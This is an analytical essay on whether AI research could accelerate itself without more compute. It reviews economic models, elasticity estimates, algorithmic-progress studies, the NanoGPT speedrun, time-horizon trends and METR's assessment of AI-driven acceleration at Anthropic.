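The most important disagreement is over whether a fixed compute stock means a fixed number of experiments. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run an AI researcher, both inputs in the substitution formula grow in proportion to A. Research output then also grows in proportion to A, whatever the elasticity, so the ceiling disappears and the condition for acceleration goes back to r > 1.

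Fixed compute still partly limits progress if efficiency gains increase the number of useful experiments more slowly than the number of AI researchers. For example, a tenfold gain in efficiency might make ten times as many AI researchers available but allow only √10, or about three, times as many useful experiments. In that case, if the elasticity is below one, the number of experiments eventually limits the pace of progress, and r must be above two for progress to keep accelerating. If the number of useful experiments doesn't rise at all, progress can't keep accelerating at any value of r.

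That last case applies if only tests near the size of the largest training runs are informative, as sceptics claim. But some evidence suggests that small tests can stand in for big ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI accurately predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. However, OpenAI was predicting how a method it had already chosen would perform at a larger scale. Predicting which of many new methods will work best at that scale may be harder, since a method that looks useless in a small model can be valuable in a large one.

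Growing compute may also have created new improvements to discover. Eth and Davidson note that each increase in scale let researchers look for improvements where nobody could look before, and find the easy ones. If compute stayed fixed, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale, and returns to research could diminish faster than they have in the past.

In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms can be useless without more training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithmic quality times training compute, A × T. The appendix compares this with min(A, T) × T. Under the second formula, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until developers get more training compute, no matter how many further discoveries AI researchers make. Real algorithms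 are unlikely to behave so neatly, but the example shows that compute could hold back a takeoff even if experiments required none, because the discoveries might need a bigger training run to be useful.

Davidson concludes that the elasticity for AI research is probably between five sixths and one, and that compute is unlikely to limit progress until cognitive labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. But with a thousand times the labour, research would run 10 times as fast at the low end of that range and 32 times as fast at the high end, so fixed compute would noticeably hold research back fairly early. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

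### The time each generation takes

Equations like these treat improvement as continuous, as if each discovery made every AI researcher better at once. But many improvements reach the AI workforce only when a company trains a new model. If training each model takes about three months, a company can train four generations in a year, and each would have to be about 18 times better than the one before to reach a 100,000-fold gain. Over eighteen months, each of six generations would have to be about seven times better.

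Ord analyses the effect of such delays mathematically, with A_n as the ability of the nth generation and T_n as the time it takes to produce. If T_n can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Ability therefore can't become infinite by a particular date, however much each generation improves on the last. That would require generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many add up to a finite total, as when each generation takes half as long as the one before.

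A minimum generation time still allows progress much faster than today's. Ord describes a plausible course in which growth speeds up as AI shortens each cycle, then settles at a much higher but steady exponential rate once the cycles can't get shorter, and finally levels off as AI nears a limit on what it can achieve. For people hoping to respond, the steady rate would matter far more than whether the equation leads to infinity.

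Companies could also shorten the training cycle. In Eth and Davidson's example, a developer could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Developers could also improve existing models through fine-tuning or better software around the model, without training a new one from scratch. Ord doubts that improving this software, the quickest of these loops, could go far alone, because an unchanged model can gain only so much from it. Training time seems more likely to limit the speed of a takeoff than to prevent one.

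### Tadepalli's model

If A stands for efficiency, the basic equation describes a growing number of AI researchers that never get smarter. It also implies that enough poor researchers could replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

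Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, divides research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. A fixed number of people do the remaining tasks, and the amount of compute is also fixed.

Suppose first that efficiency improves but capability doesn't. The tasks that AI can do come to need very little compute, so the speed of research is limited by the people doing the rest. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can make research at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)) times as fast as people working alone, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, automating half the tasks speeds up research by up to about 6 times, and automating 90% by up to about 370 times.

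If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to run all of it, so the AI workforce is spread more thinly and doesn't grow. Acceleration therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and whichever improves more slowly eventually determines the pace.

#### The two returns

The model gives each kind of progress its own return to research effort, and both returns have to be above one. The return for efficiency is the same r as before. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07.

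The return on capability measures how fast the limit set by human-only tasks rises. Tadepalli estimates it from a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. According to the testing organisation METR, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more compute, and calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These figures give a return of 3.45.

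| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both returns | – | – | 49% |

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. Progress accelerated in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor to support such an estimate.

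The capability estimate looks well above one, but it depends on how much research work consists of very long tasks, which Tadepalli infers from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks over one hour would lower the estimate to about 1.4. Because this is still above one, the finding that capability is probably not the main obstacle is fairly robust within the model.

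The efficiency estimate is much more fragile. It is a weighted average of four growth rates. Three are between 0.92 and 1.17, but the fourth is only 0.09 because it counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training. If those were the only improvements available on a fixed compute stock, the return would be about 0.1 and progress would quickly die out. Using only the highest of the four rates would give a return of about 1.4. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

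Tadepalli's central estimate counts only staff as a research input, although experiment compute was growing at the same time. Counting both raises the growth rate of research inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15, which would lower the return on efficiency to 0.8. Tadepalli's simulations include this higher rate, but only as the end of a range.

#### What the model leaves out

In Tadepalli's model, compute is used only to run AI researchers, not to run experiments or train the next model. The 49% therefore describes whether AI labour could drive an acceleration if compute for experiments and training did not run short. It is not evidence against the compute-limited case, which is mainly about those two uses.

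Other omissions make the model underestimate how much AI could speed up research. It assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it can't represent fully automated research. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at that task, whereas some forecasters expect this kind of judgement to drive a takeoff.

### Whether today's AI has reached the threshold

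The models of full automation are of little use for understanding the present, when people still direct most AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates how much more productive AI would have to make today's researchers for progress to keep accelerating on its own. It models a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its steps, so one weak step can stop the acceleration.

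The calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. A 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency has been worth about 6.5 points on the index. If r is one, as the paper assumes, research effort also has to rise 2.7-fold to produce the next such gain. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%.

The actual figure is probably lower. Between February 2025 and spring 2026, Anthropic's models gained about 16 points, and by the end of that period its engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. That implies a gain of 9% per point, but the engineers were probably overestimating. However, this is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, and would fall to about 10% if r were 1.5.

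### If compute keeps growing

In reality compute will probably keep growing, and Eth and Davidson argue that this makes an intelligence explosion more likely. In the basic equation, however, steady growth in compute doesn't change the condition for acceleration. If r is above one, progress accelerates even when compute is fixed, and compute growth only makes this happen sooner. If r is below one, compute growth keeps progress from dying away, but progress still settles at a steady rate.

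That steady rate depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If AI does all the research and compute grows by a factor g each year, effective compute eventually grows by g^(1/(1−r)) a year. With r at 0.7, effective compute would grow about 21-fold a year if compute grew 2.5-fold, and less than fivefold if compute grew 1.6-fold. A 100,000-fold gain in effective compute would take less than four years at the first rate and more than seven at the second.

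## Statistical and experimental estimates of how much progress depends on compute

Theory alone can't settle whether AI researchers could manage without more chips, because that depends on numbers such as the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. When debating this question, Epoch AI's researchers used a figure estimated from American factories. Whitfill and Wu made a first estimate for AI research itself, using data on DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

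### How AI companies divided their spending

Whitfill and Wu reason that a company trying to keep costs down will use more of an input when it gets cheaper. How far the company shifts towards the cheaper input shows how easily one can replace the other. If K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of compute, then

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

and the slope, σ, is the elasticity. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, the slope is 2.58. A halving in the relative price of compute therefore went with about six times as much compute per employee. An elasticity that far above one would mean that labour readily replaces compute, and that a fixed stock of chips would not hold AI researchers back much.

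In their other specification, Whitfill and Wu measure compute by how many experiments it can run at close to the size of the largest models. This number is research compute divided by training compute, so it falls when training runs grow and research compute doesn't. The change adds a term for training compute to the equation, and the estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in economic theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

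Counting research compute in full-sized experiments instead of FLOP can reverse the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff, companies respond by using 380 times as much research compute per employee, and training runs grow a thousandfold. Counted in FLOP, a tenfold fall in price led to a 380-fold rise in use, an elasticity of 2.58. But a full-sized experiment now needs a thousand times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs a hundred times as much as before. Companies run 0.38 times as many of these experiments per employee. Counted this way, the same purchases give an elasticity of only about 0.2, because a hundredfold rise in price cut use by less than two-thirds.

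Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates on different parts of the data.

| Data | Elasticity, counting compute | Elasticity, counting frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which slightly overstates how well the last row matches the others. Its elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling on the speed of research, though a high one, at over 300 times the original pace if labour and compute have equal weights. That elasticity is also within the range of five-sixths to one that Davidson proposed on other grounds.

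The data are weakest for research compute, where they matter most. AI companies rarely disclose this figure, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation fits the data almost perfectly. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The ratio also looks doubtful, because Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

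The first estimate has a different problem. The equation treats all growth in compute purchases as a response to lower prices, but companies bought more compute in these years largely because bigger models turned out to work better. Whitfill and Wu note that if the first specification were right, adding training compute to it should not have changed the estimate. The change is evidence against 2.58 but gives little support to −0.10, since both specifications could be wrong.

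Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the existing data are less reliable than most people realise and that experiments are now the best way to improve on them. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. In one possible design, an AI company would randomly give some research teams ten times the usual labour, most of it from AI, and a tenth of the usual compute. If the two inputs have equal weights, those teams would progress at the normal pace if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were one, at a fifth of that pace if it were 0.5, and at about three and a half times the normal pace if it were 2.58. Even a small trial could distinguish results this different.

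To choose between the two specifications, the company would also have to test each team's improvements in a much larger training run, which only a few companies could afford. If improvements found with little compute still worked at that scale, frontier experiments would matter less than the second specification assumes.

### A model in which progress follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the dependence on compute as given and ask what a slowdown would cost. Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experiment compute. In the long run,

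growth in time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. The number ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same, and λ/β is the return on experiment compute. If both are constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons.

To check whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within a family differ in size and training compute but share nearly the same methods. If ε is constant, time horizon should rise in a straight line with compute on a logarithmic scale, with the same slope in both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation across 30 results, and 95% after a correction for the fact that Llama models of different sizes trained on the same amount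 of text. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

That is decent evidence that training compute has had a steady effect over about four orders of magnitude. But it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests. More importantly, the test covers only half of the model and doesn't address the disputed half, which is whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress.

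The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. The first model able to do month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the first able to do them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than it would without the slowdown. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after growth slows. The delay for doing week-long tasks half the time is only two years, but it would be seven if the returns to training compute are diminishing, for which there is weak evidence in the data.

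These delays aren't evidence that compute would limit a takeoff, because the model assumes that it would. The equation for algorithmic progress doesn't include labour, so adding a million AI researchers wouldn't speed up progress in the model. Whitfill and colleagues say that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, and that the forecasts hold only until one begins.

They also checked what happens if labour matters, with an elasticity of one. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But this assumes that labour grows as fast as OpenAI's human staff, about 1.6-fold a year. If the research workforce grew tenfold a year, as it might once AI systems made up most of it, the same formula implies that the extra labour would more than offset a halving of compute growth from its recent rate.

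### Where better algorithms come from

Algorithmic progress could depend on the size of training runs as well as on the compute available for experiments. Some methods may improve efficiency much more in large runs than in small ones, so efficiency would appear to improve even if only the runs had grown.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used data from hundreds of published models to estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. They cautioned that the calculation ignored how the value of a method changes with scale. Later work has had to explain their estimate.

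In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find those gains by experiment. They trained small language models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements overlapped, and the full set produced only a 7.9-fold gain. Even with generous allowances for methods they didn't test, the total gain for small models stayed below a hundredfold.

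Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they varied the size of the models. Before 2017, most language models used a design called the LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it, takes in a whole passage at once. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023.

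| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Reduction in compute needed |
| --- | --- |
| Transformers instead of LSTMs | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and data (the Chinchilla rule) | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The two sources that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. Improvements that help at every scale amount to about 9% a year, the lowest of Tadepalli's four rates of efficiency progress.

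The 352-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation, however. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, training a model of that size takes about 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the scale in the table, so small errors in the slopes would change the figure a lot. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data.

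Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They are right about existing methods, because the Transformer's advantage grows only when training runs get larger. But a new design with a similar advantage at today's scale would deliver the whole gain at once, on chips that companies already own. Progress on fixed compute would then depend on how often AI researchers could invent such designs.

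Researchers with little compute might struggle to recognise an improvement that helps most at scale. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that these improvements also take the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues likewise warn that small experiments can miss them. The Transformer is a partial counterexample, since its eightfold lead showed up in models small enough for a university to train.

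#### The NanoGPT speed contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that provides a rare record of progress on a fixed set of chips. Contestants train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, to a set level of accuracy as fast as they can on eight H100s. METR (2026) examined all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

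Most of the improvement came from shallow and moderate ideas, such as adjusting settings or adopting a newly released software library, which METR found together gave a 21-fold gain. When the ideas are grouped by origin, techniques imported directly from elsewhere gave a 6.7-fold gain, adaptations of existing work 3-fold, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. Some of these inventions were also useful outside the contest. For example, developers used a training method called Muon in the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

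A later METR study, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, estimated that each 1% gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of human work. If that held throughout, the 33-fold improvement by then took about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's work. People clearly made progress without more hardware for each run. But these runs last minutes, so contestants could test almost any idea. The contest shows how fast people can improve algorithms when experiments need little compute, whereas the compute-limited case involves experiments that need a lot.

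It also overstates the pace of new discovery, because the starting point was close to a 2019 design and early contestants were catching up with published research. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the study by Gundlach and colleagues, spreads the gain over the seven years since 2019 and gets 1.6-fold a year, almost the same rate as the original study implies for models of about this size. Better data would raise the rate to about 2.2-fold. Some of the tricks probably wouldn't work in larger models.

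AI systems could in principle do much of this shallow work. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep idea, though neither do most of the recent human records. METR did not know how much compute the agents used or how often they failed. In a separate note, METR (2026) cautions that people mostly report the successes of such systems, so these records are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research.

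### The acceleration after 2024

The growth of time horizons has sped up. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, their growth should have stayed steady while compute growth did. The original METR data, which Whitfill and colleagues used, showed time horizons doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, an update from METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days for the whole period but only 131 days since 2023. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at 3.6 months.

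A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, compared with 3.3-fold on the original seven-month trend. If fivefold yearly growth in compute produced the original trend, then under the proportional model compute would have to grow about 23-fold a year to produce the faster one. Public data on training runs since early 2025 are thin, but nothing in them suggests growth anywhere near that.

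Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same break in other measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each measure's record and compared how well they predicted the following six months. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

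Reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation, and it might offer only a one-off gain. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning. The developer can increase that amount fiftyfold while increasing its total training compute by only half, so capabilities may improve rapidly while total compute stays near its trend. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, its compute can grow only as fast as the total does, and progress should slow again.

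The size and duration of the acceleration don't fit a single jump very well. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. At the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured, this would lengthen time horizons 2.8-fold, or one and a half doublings. Two years at 3.6 months per doubling adds more than three doublings to the old trend, so the switch would explain a little under half of the excess. Further growth in reinforcement learning could explain the rest, but if the easy part of that growth had ended, progress should have slowed during 2026. METR's figures don't show a slowdown, though METR also changed its tasks during the year, which makes its January and November rates hard to compare.

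Inference compute may also have contributed to the progress. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models' extra inference compute arrived within months of the heavier use of reinforcement learning. If it did contribute, training compute alone would understate how much computing the progress required. The argument that compute limits progress could still hold, since inference also needs chips, but a forecast based on the size of training runs would not.

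AI may also have started to speed up its own development. AP (2026), citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. AI's help can't explain why the acceleration began in 2024, when AI contributed much less to research, but it could help explain why the acceleration has lasted.

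Part of the acceleration may be specific to the tests. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts at an unusual machine-learning problem without outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. Some of METR's newer tasks call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

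The gap looks even larger in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the trends implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trends predicted. A takeoff would depend more on this kind of work than on tests with checkable answers, so the 3.6-month doubling probably overstates how fast AI is approaching the ability to do research alone.

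The acceleration is still strong evidence against a fixed ratio between compute and progress. Parker Whitfill worked on both the substitution estimates and the time-horizon model. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote that shortages of compute, data or experiments could each make an acceleration fizzle out. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

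The acceleration also means that a compute slowdown could come too late to delay some milestones. In November 2026 the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks. If those horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a working month, about 170 hours, around September 2027. In OpenAI's projection, compute growth slows only from about 2028, after models would have reached that milestone on tasks of this kind.

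## What has been observed inside AI companies

Outsiders can see how well a new model does on tests, but not how many chips, people and AI agents a company used to build it. This makes it hard to tell from public data alone whether AI is speeding up AI research or companies are just running more experiments on more chips. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal records, and METR published its findings on November 5.

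A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies. Anthropic did, however, give METR free use of its models for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

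*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR used Anthropic's test scores for the company's unreleased models, along with the date each model became available to most staff. METR did not try the models itself. The internal release dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it.

### Twice the earlier pace

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

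The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only errors in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a time before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is.

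Anthropic's internal estimate was similar. The company wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If METR is right, this is the best evidence yet that a company can speed up its progress without speeding up the growth of its training runs. But Anthropic's compute kept growing quickly throughout, so this does not show progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, the scenario that economic models of a software intelligence explosion describe.

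METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

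Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine and dispute the 1.9, but they have to take the 80% and the absence of bottlenecks largely on trust. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have resolved this, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

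### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, for reasons explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress in effective compute comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better software. If training compute grows no faster than before, any speed-up has to come from software. When software accounts for a share s of normal progress, it has to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the total rate. It has to improve 3 times as fast if its share is a half, and 2.5 times as fast if its share is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimates.

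Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that the boost needed today is tenfold.

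Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treats this as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji.

Measures of output are somewhat more reliable but harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, if each line of code is as good as before. That is one METR researcher's opinion, and some colleagues disagree.

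Limited human attention may be keeping the gains from being larger. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half their working week.

### Tadepalli's reply

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic could have been running many more experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argued on November 28, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to run more. Researchers who can write code faster have more ideas ready to test, so each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable.

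To estimate the effect, Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research compute. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. If the price of compute and the value of each unit of progress to the company stay constant, the company should buy compute until the value of one more unit of compute falls to its price. That value is proportional to K^0.55 × C^(−0.55), so the best amount of compute also rises K-fold. Software progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast.

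On a logarithmic scale, the extra labour accounts for 55% of that gain and the extra compute for 45%. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration, so applying this split attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI itself and 36% to research compute. The other 20% comes from factors METR did not credit to AI, such as hiring.

If productivity tripled and Anthropic also tripled its research compute relative to the old trend, software would improve three times as fast. With software supplying half of progress, the overall pace would double. If research compute stayed on its old trend, the same productivity gain would make software improve only 3^0.55 = 1.8 times as fast, and the overall pace would rise by about 40%, less than half as much as in the first case.

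The formula also implies that if researchers were 12 times as productive and had 12 times as much research compute, software would improve 12 times as fast, far faster than anything METR found. So either the true productivity gain is much smaller than the staff polls suggest, or research compute has grown much less than Tadepalli's basic calculation assumes.

Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that needed a day or two of coding, and that AI now let them test many more ideas. Another described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, includes this remark.

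METR may have credited AI with the effect of the extra compute, since the compute was worth having only because AI had made researchers faster. That is reasonable if the question is what set off the acceleration, but the compute-limited case depends on what would have happened without the extra chips. METR also saw no bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli attributes to Anthropic's ability to keep adding compute. If that is right, we can infer little from the finding about a company that can't.

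### The cost of extra compute

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same, which Tadepalli concedes is probably false. To expand research compute, Anthropic has to buy or rent more chips in a tight market, or take them from training and paying customers. If the cost of one more unit rises by a factor of m each time research compute doubles, the best response to a K-fold gain in productivity is to expand research compute by a factor of K^(0.55/(0.55 + log₂ m)). The figures below apply this formula to a threefold gain.

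| Rise in the cost of extra compute per doubling | Research compute, relative to trend | AI's share of the joint effect of AI and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 3.0× | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5× | 1.7× | 72% | 57% |
| 2× | 1.5× | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5× | 1.4× | 81% | 64% |
| 4× | 1.3× | 85% | 68% |

According to Barlark, Tadepalli finds that AI's share reaches 80% only if costs rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. In the table, this share is 80% of the joint effect but less than two-thirds of the total acceleration.

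Market prices suggest a much gentler rise. Rents for AI chips went up by only about 30% in early 2026, while *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that the company's spending is quadrupling each year. The quantity of compute needed is a bigger difficulty. If research compute was already growing fourfold a year, tripling it relative to trend within a year would mean a twelvefold increase. If research started with half of the company's compute and the total stayed on trend, research compute could at most double relative to trend, and that would leave nothing for training or customers.

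Unless Anthropic's total compute grew unusually fast, a full threefold expansion was not feasible, and AI's share is probably above 44%. The middle rows of the table look more realistic, but even in those rows, research compute grows 40–70% beyond its trend and contributes noticeably.

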